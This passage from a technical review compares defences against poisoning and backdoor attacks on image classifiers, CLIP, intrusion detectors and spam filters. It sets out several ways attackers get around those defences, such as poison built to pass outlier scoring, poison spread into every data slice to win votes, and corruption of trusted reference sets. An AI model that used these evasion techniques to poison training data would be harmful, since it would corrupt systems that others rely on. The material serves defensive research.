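| MNTD | 1,000 MNIST digits | Ranking score (AUC) | 50% | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 GTSRB traffic signs | Attack success | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
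| I-BAU | 1,000 GTSRB traffic signs | Attack success | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | 100 CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic loss of performance with less than 1% poison, and *SAGE* repeats this claim for all five defences. The figures support the claim only for I-BAU. The sets for the other four defences contained between 1% and 20% poison. Even with 20 wrong labels in 100, training with MW-Net gave an accuracy 12 percentage points higher than training with no defence.

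The frequency detector's result may also be unusually bad. In another of the paper's BadNets experiments, the reference set was a random sample from data with 5% poison, so it would have contained about five poisoned images. The detector still caught 45% of the poison, compared with 89% when the set was clean. The damage therefore seems to depend on which poisoned images get in, or on the training run.

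### Why some defences break sooner

A classifier trained on 100 photographs can easily memorise each one. BadNets pastes the same patch onto every poisoned image, so a detector that learns to accept one of them may accept them all. The nearest-neighbour detector at the water treatment plant failed in a similar way after a few attack readings made others like them look normal.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between I-BAU and Neural Cleanse to the number of images that carry the recovered pattern. These images train the model to forget the backdoor, while any real poison in the set trains it to learn the backdoor again. I-BAU uses fewer of these images, so less poison can outweigh them.

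MW-Net was probably more robust because random errors partly cancel. With 20 wrong labels in 100, most trusted examples still move the weights towards the correct values, and the mislabelled ones move them in different directions. An attacker who mislabelled 20 cats as dogs might do more harm.

Some defences need a much larger reference set, which is harder to keep clean. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs backdoored versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each trusted image, GARD searches for a faint change across the whole image and a small patch that alter the model's representation of it as much as possible. It then trains the model to represent the altered images like the original, and also trains it on the trusted images and their captions. With 20,000 clean images, GARD reduced the success rate of the BadCLIP attack from 99.94% to 0.82%.

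Poison in the set could undermine this repair. GARD goes through the set ten times, so a poisoned image could reinforce the backdoor ten times. GARD also treats the image's existing representation as correct, which would probably protect the association that the defence is meant to remove. A smaller set would be easier to check, but GARD works less well with fewer images. A second attack, BadVision, still succeeded 88% of the time when GARD used 1,000 clean images, compared with 0.63% when it used 20,000.

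### Drawing a reference set at random

Suppose 1% of a large pool is poisoned and the defender draws 100 examples from it at random. Each draw avoids the poison with probability 0.99, so the chance that the set contains at least one poisoned example is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A random set of 1,000 examples would almost certainly contain some poison, and would have a 78% chance of containing at least eight poisoned examples, the number that disabled I-BAU.

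A defender who draws 100 examples at random needs a pool with less than one poisoned example in about 2,000 to keep the chance of drawing any poison below 5%. For GARD's 20,000 images, the limit is about one in 390,000. Random sampling therefore works only if the pool is already almost clean. Otherwise, the defender has to choose examples more carefully.

### People and outlier scores

Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies to look for poisoned images. Each person inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with their labels, and 100 of the images were poisoned. The study covered 16 attacks, with three people assigned to each. On average, they wrongly rejected 9% of the clean images.

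| What the attack changed | Poison the inspectors missed | Poison left among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8% | About 1.0% |
| Images and labels | 11% | About 1.3% |
| Images only | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

The last column is calculated from the two error rates. Even for wrong labels, which people spot most easily, inspection leaves about 1% poison, so 100 accepted images picked at random would have about a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. When the attack changes only the images, inspection hardly helps. People might do better with sharper images, since those in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide.

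Automated methods were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues used five outlier scores to pick the 100 most normal-looking images from an attacked class. One score was the distance from the class average, as in a centroid filter. The others used a reconstructed typical image, the main direction of variation, the loss early in training, and each example's influence on the model. Every method did worse than random selection against at least one of four attacks. The cleanest selection was 94% clean.

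The Narcissus attack adds a faint pattern to images, designed to make a model classify them as strong examples of their class. The defence used the trained model to reconstruct a typical member of the class, then selected the images closest to it. The attacker had in effect designed the poison to meet this standard, and in the worst case every selected image was poisoned, although poison made up only 10% of the class.

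### How Meta-Sift chooses clean examples

A defence with a reference set needs only a small part of the data, so Meta-Sift does not have to classify every example correctly. Zeng and colleagues start from the idea that a model trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poison. Ideally, they would split the data into a training part B and a remainder, and choose the split that maximises

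the sum of ℓ(θ(B); z) over all examples z outside B

where θ(B) is the model trained on B, and B contains the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the data. Testing every possible split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small network calculates the weight from the example's loss:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
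2. Take a batch of examples and calculate a trial update of the classifier, in which each example counts in proportion to its weight.
3. Adjust the weight network to increase the trial classifier's loss on the examples with low weights.
4. Update the classifier using the new weights, then move to the next batch until the second pass is complete.

If most of the data is clean, the classifier fits it first and has a higher loss on poison. The poison then gets lower weights and influences the classifier less, which further increases the difference in loss.

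Zeng and colleagues run this procedure five times with different random seeds. Each resulting model assigns weights to a version of the data with random crops, rotations, flips and blurring, because clean images should keep their high weights under such changes. Meta-Sift averages the weights and selects the examples with the highest averages from each class. On CIFAR-10, training the five models took about eight minutes in total.

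### What 100% precision covers

In each of three runs, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with no poisoned ones among them under all 12 attacks tested. It also chose only clean images from sets of traffic signs, celebrity faces and ImageNet photographs. Four of the five defences worked about as well with these reference sets as with a known clean set, or better, and the fifth, MW-Net, came close to its performance with clean data. With I-BAU, the success rate of the BadNets attack was 10.65% when Meta-Sift selected the reference set and 96.55% when the set was a random sample.

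This is strong evidence for small selections, but it doesn't establish a zero error rate. Most of the attacks poisoned only one class, and Meta-Sift selected 100 images from that class in each run. Three runs with no errors among 300 selected images are still consistent with an error rate of about 1% in that class, although a rate that high is unlikely given the same result under so many attacks.

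A later method, in *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), selected the most credible 1% of each class as clean data. The selected data was completely clean in 212 of 225 scenarios and contained some poison in the other 13.

Larger selections are also riskier. On the traffic signs, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 of 39,209 images with high precision when the attack flipped labels, but only about 2,000 when the Narcissus attack changed the images but not their labels.

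Meta-Sift also needs clean examples to be in the majority. Its selections were still clean when poison made up 40% of the attacked class, or 40% of all the data for attacks on every class. At 50%, an average of 12% to 32% of the selected examples were poisoned, depending on the attack. Zeng and colleagues consider such an attack impractical, because an attacker would need enormous access to poison half of a large dataset. But in most of their tests, the attacker had to poison only half of one class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, an attacker could do this by adding as many examples as one class already contains, or about 0.1% of the dataset.

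### Poison that resembles clean data

Poisoned examples that followed exactly the same distribution as clean ones would just be more clean data. The difficult case is poison that changes the model but has a low loss under a model trained on clean data. A correctly labelled image with a faint change can easily do both. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, counts such attacks among the most troublesome because the poison lies on or near the legitimate data.

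The tests in SAGE suggest that Meta-Sift's scores miss much of this poison. In a set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 were poisoned but correctly labelled. The tests used Meta-Sift in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. Depending on the attack, this removed between 24 and 105 poisoned images on average, whereas discarding 1,000 at random would remove 10. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 images in 200 classes, it removed 3.3 of 250 poisoned images, barely more than the 2.5 expected by chance.

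These figures mean that a defender shouldn't treat everything above the bottom 2% as clean. They are consistent with Meta-Sift's perfect selections, since poison can rank above the bottom 2% without reaching the top 2%.

Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Meta-Sift worked. The first kind added noise to the poison to reduce its loss under a model trained only on the clean data, and this loss fell from 5.135 to 0.0015 on average. The second kind trained Meta-Sift's five models themselves and added noise that raised the poison's weights. Those five models then selected only poison from the attacked class. But the defender trains new models on the altered data, and the 1,000 examples these selected were clean in every test.

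The noise also weakened some of the attacks, which makes these tests less informative.

| Attack | Success before adding noise | With noise based on a clean model | With noise based on Meta-Sift's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted label flipping | 28% | 6% | 46% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 6% | 10% |
| BadNets | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Meta-Sift clearly passed the test against the BadNets attack, which stayed effective. The noise nearly destroyed the Narcissus attack, so that result doesn't show whether correctly labelled poison could get past Meta-Sift and still work. Zeng and colleagues leave open the question of a stronger attack designed to account for how Meta-Sift retrains.

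### Using a public model as the reference

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) argues that a defence should not rely on a clean reference set, because someone has to vet it by hand. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the clean set with CLIP, a public model. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on the suspect data.

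The defence calculates two losses for every training example. CLIP's loss on the given label is high when the image and label don't match. A classifier trained on the untrusted data for five passes has an unusually low loss on many correctly labelled poisons, because it learns the trigger quickly. The defence treats an example as clean if it is in neither the highest fifth by CLIP's loss nor the lowest fifth by the classifier's loss. It treats an example as suspect if it is in the highest tenth by CLIP's loss or the lowest tenth by the classifier's loss. The defender then retrains the model on the clean group and makes it unlearn the labels of the suspect group, with CLIP's predictions as a guide.

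Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced average attack success from 97.2% to 0.2%. Xu and colleagues also gave the clean group to defences that normally need a reference set. One of these, I-BAU, reduced average attack success to 6.2% with the clean group and 30.3% with a known clean set, against four attacks with triggers that vary between images or are otherwise hard to see. Against two simpler attacks, I-BAU did worse with the clean group, leaving an average attack success of 25.7% compared with 16.5%. The clean group contained about 70% of the training data and the known clean set only 5%, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of purity from that of size.

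CLIP has to be clearly better than chance, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. The defence still worked when Xu and colleagues added noise that reduced CLIP's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 7.5%, 15 times the chance rate for 200 classes. On SVHN, a set of house-number images with ten classes, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely above chance, and one of three attacks succeeded every time. The classifier's own loss was enough to counter the other two.

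CLIP could also have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested this with BadNets, including a case where the same trigger led to the same class in both models, and attack success stayed at or below 0.6%. They attribute this mainly to the classifier's loss, which exposes such a simple trigger without CLIP's help. The result is therefore little evidence about attacks that only CLIP can detect. The version of CLIP they used was trained on about two billion images and captions, far too many to check by hand. SAGE cites work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a smaller dataset of this kind by buying expired web domains.

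### Confirmed poison as a reference

A clean reference set shows what normal data looks like but contains no examples of the attack. SAGE uses both kinds of evidence. On CIFAR-10, it needs only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate network, trained on other images, measures how similar each remaining training image is to these 22. The image's score is

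score = Σ exp(c · simⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(c · simⱼ)

where simⱼ is the similarity to verified image j, gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and c controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5.

Against three targeted attacks with correctly labelled poison, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and limited attack success to 5%. It discarded less than 2% of the training set, though between 35% and 51% of the discarded images were clean. Against four backdoor attacks, it reduced success from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only half of the poison but reduced the success of one attack from 30% to 10%.

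The balance between classes in the clean set strongly affects how many clean images SAGE removes. It removed about 200 when the clean examples came equally from each class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they came from the dataset at random.

SAGE's experiments did not include poisoned images mistakenly verified as clean, but the formula shows how much such mistakes could matter. Suppose a poisoned image is equally similar to every poisoned image in the verified set, and let b be the combined weight of the truly clean images divided by the weight of one poisoned image. With no mistakes, the image's score is 2/(2 + b), so SAGE removes it if b is at most 2. With one mistake, the score is 2/(3 + b), so SAGE removes it only if b is at most 1. With two mistakes, the score is 2/(4 + b), which is always below 0.5, so SAGE keeps the image.

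Two mistakes are unlikely in such a small set. If 10% of the attacked class is poisoned and the defender takes two images from it without inspecting them, there is a 1% chance that both are poisoned and a 19% chance that at least one is. Finding confirmed poison may be harder. If 1% of all examples are poisoned, a defender would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones, or about 1,400 if inspectors recognise only 14% of poisoned images.

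SAGE also assumes that the confirmed poisoned examples resemble the others. An attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, though this might weaken the attack. The paper leaves this attack for future work.

### When trusted data also sets the threshold

Some new defences still assume a clean reference set. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 trusted images per class. For each training image, it finds the mixture of trusted images that best reproduces the image's features, then subtracts that mixture. If the remainders in one class share an unusually strong direction, SCR discards the images whose remainders extend furthest along it. Across 12 attacks and three datasets, it caught at least 98% of the poison in every test and discarded fewer than 2% of the clean images on average.

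The trusted images also set the threshold for flagging an image, which is roughly their average score plus 2.5 standard deviations. Poison among them raises both terms. If 10% of a class is poisoned, 30 random images from it will include three poisoned ones on average, and at least one 96% of the time. If these three score as high as the rest of the poison and the clean images score close to zero, the threshold rises to about 86% of the poison's score. A fourth poisoned image would raise it to about 100%. The mixtures can also include poisoned images, which shrinks the remainders that SCR looks for.

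In their study of the water treatment plant, Ozbek and colleagues kept these two effects separate by setting every threshold on clean data. Even so, three of the detectors missed more than 70% of attacks in at least one test. A neural network that examined sequences of readings had the highest F1 score on clean data, 0.881, but its score fell to about 0.440 when the researchers added random attack readings equal to 1% of the clean training data. They had chosen the network's settings partly for how well it performed under contamination.

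They acknowledge that thresholds set on clean data may be optimistic. Attack readings can enter the training data when someone records the time of an attack incorrectly or merges files carelessly, and the same mistake could easily affect the data used to set the threshold. A threshold chosen to avoid false alarms on those readings would then let similar attacks through.

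## Ways to protect the initialisation data

The simplest way to protect a class average is to replace it with a statistic that a few distant examples can't move far. Defenders can also split the data and compare the parts, check a small portion by hand, or restrict who may contribute. None of the studies below tested its method on a centroid or slab filter that protects an online learner, so the figures here for those filters are calculated from the earlier examples.

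### Medians

In the two-feature example, the 100 clean examples of the positive class average 1 on the first feature, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Adding 20 poisoned examples at −3 lowers the average to 0.33. The median falls only to about 0.92, because it moves from the middle of the clean values to roughly the 40th lowest, and moving the poison farther out would not lower it any more. With τ = 0.8, a centroid filter that uses medians enters the easy regime at about 50 poisoned examples, compared with six for one that uses means.

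This advantage disappears when there are many features. If the defender takes the median of each feature separately, the attacker can shift all the medians at once. In the example with 100 features, poison equal to 20% of the clean data can shift each median by 0.076, which moves the estimated centre by 0.76. The poison only has to lie on the chosen side of every median, so points 0.1 below the class average on each feature are enough. These points don't look unusual, because they are at a distance of 1 from the average, while a typical clean example is at a distance of 3.

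Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, describe this as a general problem. If the error in each coordinate is proportional to the share of poisoned data, the total error grows with both that share and the square root of the number of features. They point out that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples, has the same weakness.

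Medians also work poorly for word counts. Most words appear in fewer than half of all messages, so their median count is zero in both classes. A slab filter built on these medians would ignore almost every word, including the ones that best distinguish spam from legitimate mail.

### Looking for excess variance

The method that Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed instead relies on the fact that poison can't move an average without also stretching the data. Suppose poison makes up a share ε of all examples and shifts the average by a distance s. It then adds at least

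s² (1 − ε) / ε

to the variance in the direction of the shift. The number of features does not appear in this formula. In the 100-feature example, poison equal to 20% of the clean data is one sixth of the total. If every poisoned point lies 3.5 from the clean class average in the same direction, the average shifts by 0.58. The variance in that direction then rises by 1.7, and the clean data has a variance of only 0.09.

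Spectral filtering looks for such directions:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining examples.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each example lies from the middle along that direction, discard those in the part of the tail that holds more examples than clean data would put there, and start again.

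The singular-value filter from the earlier batch experiments does almost the opposite, because it treats directions with a lot of variation as normal.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) proves two guarantees for data with d features. Both hold with probability at least 9/10 against an attacker who sees all the clean examples and replaces a share ε of them with anything.

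- If the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the error is at most of the order of ε√log(1/ε). The defender needs roughly d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.
- If all the defender knows is that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most of the order of σ√ε, with about (d/ε) log d examples.

The table compares the estimates in the 100-feature example. It assumes plenty of data, poison equal to 20% of the clean examples in each class, and every poisoned example within 3.5 of its clean class average. In the last row, the filter tolerates variance up to 1.9 times the clean value, a common setting for this amount of poison, and the attacker stays just below that limit.

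| Estimate of the class average | Shift an attacker can cause | Turn of the slab, averages at +1 and −1 | Turn of the slab, averages at +0.2 and −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 36° | Any angle |
| Median of each feature | 0.76 | 39° | 81° |
| Geometric median | 0.61 | 38° | Any angle |
| Mean after spectral filtering | 0.14 | 8° | 44° |

Spectral filtering nearly solves the problem when the classes are far apart. When they overlap, its error, though small, is large compared with the distance between the class averages, and the slab can still turn by 44 degrees.

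### What spectral filtering needs

The guarantees require far more data than most initialisation sets contain. The 2017 tests used 100 to 400 features, 10% poison and 10d/ε² examples, where d is the number of features and ε is the poisoned fraction, for a total of 100,000 to 400,000 examples. Wang and Chaudhuri's initialisation set for MNIST had 1,000 images with 784 features. In the 2017 tests, the filter's error was almost the same as that of the clean examples alone, while the errors of the ordinary mean and the geometric median grew with the number of features.

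With so few examples, clean data seems to have excess variance too. If there are 100 features and 100 clean examples, chance alone makes the largest measured variance about four times the true one, so a limit of 1.9 would make the filter discard honest examples. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, corrected this by adding to the threshold a term in √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of examples. Several methods then typically came close to the average of the clean examples, even with very little data. A variant that scores each example in many directions at once was the most consistent, though its advantage depended on the clean data being roughly normally distributed. But no method can remove the ordinary sampling error. In the 100-feature example, that error is about 0.3 with 100 clean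 examples per class, which is more than the poison could add.

The defender must also know how much the clean data varies. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, note that no method can guarantee a good estimate without an upper limit on the variance of the clean data. They suggest measuring this variance on a small clean sample, but a defender with a corrupted initialisation set may not have one. An attacker who poisons that sample could raise the filter's threshold and then hide more poison below it. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) avoids a preset threshold by stopping when the largest variance no longer changes much from one round to the next.

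Choudhary and colleagues also found a weakness in filtering much larger vectors. Finding the direction of greatest variance takes too long when each example has millions of components, as a neural network's gradients do, so practical versions cut the vectors into chunks and filter each chunk separately. An attacker can cause a small error in every chunk, and the errors add up as they do with medians. With 20% of the vectors corrupted, their attack lowered the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10%, whereas earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5%. A filter with a few hundred features can process them all together, which avoids this problem.

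A more likely problem with such a filter is that it removes unusual honest examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues added noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, in which the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Their filter removed most of the noise and recovered the map, but it also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey. Cleaning a spam filter's initialisation set could likewise remove examples from a small group of customers who write in another language, and the spam filter would then reject their mail throughout the stream.

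### Letting slices of the data vote

Spectral filtering ignores when each example in the initialisation set arrived. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) used arrival times to clean the training data for network intrusion detectors. They reasoned that a given attack usually appears in a few short periods, so a detector trained on a different period should still flag it as abnormal.

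Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic to three web servers and split the first 300 hours into three-hour slices. They trained a small detector, or micro-model, on each slice. All 100 micro-models classified every packet in the next 100 hours, and the system discarded a packet if the share of micro-models that classified it as abnormal exceeded a threshold V. They trained the final detector on the remaining packets and tested it on the last 100 hours. The table shows the share of attack packets that two existing detectors detected.

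| Server | Anagram, raw training data | Anagram, cleaned data | Payl, raw training data | Payl, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 77% |
| www | 0% | 100% | 40% | 61% |
| lists | 0% | 100% | 64% | 87% |

After cleaning, Anagram raised false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets. Payl's false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 6.6% on the first server and from 6.0% to 10.4% on the second, but fell from 64% to 2.4% on the third. Of these experiments, the third server's result comes closest to a test of a centroid filter, because Payl stores a separate centroid for each packet length. The raw data had produced a misleading centroid for packets of length 161. Cleaning removed it, and Payl used the centroid for length 178 instead.

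These figures come from favourable conditions. Cretu and colleagues chose V to give the best detection, and the test traffic contained only a few kinds of attack, all of which targeted the same forum software and also appeared in the training data.

### Why persistent poison wins the vote

The vote works only if most slices are free of the attack. With V at 0.35, the system keeps a packet if at least 65 of the 100 micro-models classify it as normal. When Cretu and colleagues put one kind of attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. An attacker who starts early and constantly sends a little poison can therefore defeat the vote.

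Varied poison was much less successful. Another test put 20 copies of malicious code into every slice, each rewritten by a tool so that no two looked alike. The micro-models still unanimously flagged the 100 further copies in the data to be cleaned, because learning some versions had not made the others look normal.

A centroid filter would lose this advantage, because poison can shift an average without repeating itself. Suppose the two-feature example has 1,000 clean examples of the positive class, and the defender divides them into ten slices, builds a centroid filter with τ = 0.8 from each and follows the majority vote. An attacker with access on a single day could add 200 examples to one slice. Those examples would reduce the average of the undivided set to 0.33, but with voting they change only one vote in ten. An attacker who can reach every slice needs only 36 poisoned examples, six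 in each of six slices. Moving the average of the undivided set below 0.8 would take 53, so voting weakens the defence against this attacker.

*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for the median of means, which averages each block of data and takes the median of the results. With k blocks, about k/2 well-placed points of unlimited size can be enough to break it. Limiting the length of each point weakens its effect, which is why the attacker above needs six per slice.

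Using more slices raises the minimum number of examples an attacker must poison. Each example belongs to one slice, so it can change at most one vote, and overturning a unanimous decision among 100 slices takes at least 50 poisoned examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists several training methods that use this idea and need no clean validation data. But small slices give poor estimates. With ten examples per class, sampling error alone tilts a slab by about 34 degrees in the 100-feature example with averages at +1 and −1, although the errors of different slices partly cancel in the vote.

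### Comparing data between sites

To counter persistent poison, Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites at different organisations share models of the traffic they have rejected as abnormal. If one site has learned to accept an attack that its partners have rejected, the partners' models can expose the mistake.

They tested this by poisoning one server at a time with each of four attacks. On average, the poisoned detectors caught 45% to 52% of attack packets. Deleting everything that also appeared in the partners' abnormal models restored detection to 100%, but it raised false alarms to roughly double or more, because traffic that is odd at one site can be normal at another. A slower version removed the training packets that matched a partner's abnormal model and retrained the detector. This also restored full detection, without increasing false alarms, but it took 11 to 33 minutes, compared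 with less than half a minute for the first method.

This defence fails if the attacker poisons all the sites at once. A dishonest partner could also describe legitimate traffic as abnormal so that the others block it, a problem that Cretu and colleagues leave to future work. Spam filters might suit such sharing because spammers send similar messages to many organisations, but this also makes it easier to poison all the filters.

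### Learning from a few verified examples

No vote or median can work if poison outnumbers clean data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a defender can still narrow the possibilities to a short list, then use a few trusted examples to choose from it. The paper calls this semi-verified learning. The defender needs the trusted examples because half of the data might be real and the other half an exact copy shifted to different values, and nothing in the data would show which half is real.

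Let g be the share of honest examples among n untrusted ones, with no restriction on the rest. For estimating an average in d dimensions, their theorem says that if the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction and n is at least d/g, an efficient algorithm can produce a list of about 1/g candidates. With high probability, at least one of them is within a distance of the order of

σ √(log(2/g) / g)

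of the true average. If at least 51% of the data is honest, one candidate is enough and the defender needs no verified examples.

The algorithm first gives every example its own estimate of the average, but keeps all the estimates inside one small ellipse. An example can pull the result far away only by stretching the ellipse, and the algorithm reduces the influence of examples that stretch it too much. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters and takes one candidate from each.

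Choosing among the candidates takes very little verified data, and the amount needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the 100-feature example, suppose two candidates are 2 apart and one of them is correct. Clean examples vary by just 0.3 along the line between the two, so a single verified example is closer to the wrong candidate only about 0.04% of the time. Candidates that are very close together are harder to tell apart, but picking the wrong one matters less because it is still close to the correct one.

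The verified examples must come from the same distribution as the honest data. If staff verify only messages that are easy to judge, or only those from well-known customers, the examples may point to the wrong candidate even if they are genuine. The method also depends entirely on a tiny verified set. If that set has only one example, an attacker who corrupts it can choose the candidate.

### When the untrusted data adds little

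The accuracy is modest. With 30% honest data and σ = 0.3, the formula gives an error of about 0.75, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. Averaging 16 verified examples would give about the same error without any untrusted data. So the method helps most when the defender has far fewer verified examples than features. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) similarly criticises earlier methods for producing lists too inaccurate for verified data to select a good answer from them.

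Charikar and colleagues also proved a general version for learning problems with a convex loss. From the untrusted data alone, their algorithm finds a small ellipse of models, at least one of which has an expected loss within a constant times

S r / √g

of the best possible. Here r is the greatest length a model may have, and S measures how much the honest examples' gradients vary in any one direction. If the loss depends on the model only through a single score θ·x, one verified example can be enough to find a model nearly as good as the best in the ellipse.

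For linear classifiers, though, Charikar and colleagues call the limit "essentially vacuous". A model with all its weights at zero has a logistic loss of 0.69, and the theorem guarantees no lower loss. A defender would therefore do better to use semi-verified learning for finding a filter's class averages than for training the classifier itself. Even then, the theory covers one fixed batch, not how a filter built from the chosen average would perform in a stream.

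Meta-Sift could supply a larger verified set, but only if most of the data is clean. In that case, the defender could estimate the average without verified examples.

### Controlling who supplies the data

All these methods use the data to estimate which examples are clean. A defender often also knows where each example came from, which is more useful.

If each contributor can supply only a limited share of the initialisation data, the damage an attacker can do depends on how many accounts they control. The formula for how far poison can turn the slab, sin φ = 2αR/‖d‖, shows how strict the limit must be. In the 100-feature example with R = 4 and averages at +1 and −1, poison must stay below 4.3% of the clean data to keep the slab within 10 degrees of its true direction. If each account can supply one example and there are 1,000 honest users, the attacker needs about 43 accounts to exceed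 that. With averages at +0.2 and −0.2, about nine accounts are enough. The limit is useful when accounts are expensive or tied to real people, such as a company's employees. It would do little against the groups that reported huge volumes of spam to Gmail as legitimate, unless Gmail could tell which accounts belonged together.

Large image collections have no such control over contributors. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, warn that collecting data automatically from anonymous, unvetted sources gives attackers several ways to poison it. One of the systems they describe starts with a small set of high-quality seed images, searches 1.2 billion web images for similar ones and ends up with 142 million. Like an initialisation set, the seeds determine what the system accepts, so a poisoned seed could bring in many more images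 like it. Attackers who know the seeds can also design web images to resemble them.

Gupta and Passerone's defence checks a collection of images before training. It converts each image into features with an existing model, then uses a conventional classifier to separate poisoned images from clean ones. They tested 20 versions of the defence on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack. Support vector machines performed best, including on datasets that differed from the training data. But the classifier learns from examples of known attacks, so a new kind of attack may require a new classifier. The classifier's training data also needs protection.

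### Freezing, auditing and updating

Freezing the initialisation set prevents an attacker from adding to it later. NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning recommends a related precaution for web datasets, in which providers publish cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if the data changes) and anyone who downloads the data checks their copy against them. This would detect images replaced by an attacker who bought an expired domain, but not poison that was already there when the provider computed the hashes.

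To check for poison already in the set, the defender can audit a random sample. In the example with averages at +1 and −1, enough poison to turn the slab by 10 degrees would make up about 4% of all examples. Inspecting 70 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example, if the inspectors always recognise poison. With averages at +0.2 and −0.2, they would have to inspect about 350. If they recognise only 14% of poisoned examples, the best rate people achieved when attackers changed images but not labels, they would have to inspect about 510 in the first case instead of 70. Auditing therefore requires far fewer inspections to detect false labels than subtle changes. It can also only give the defender reason to distrust the set, because removing the few poisoned examples in the sample leaves the rest in place.

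The defender eventually has to replace a frozen set, and each replacement gives attackers another opportunity. The defender should audit the new set before the filter uses its averages. The defender can also measure how far d has turned since the last version, but an attacker may spread the change over several updates, as in gradual drift. Ten updates that each turn the slab by 5 degrees in the same direction would look harmless individually but turn it by 50 degrees in total. Also comparing each new version with the first audited one would reveal the change, but the defender would still have to find out whether the attacker or honest users had caused it.
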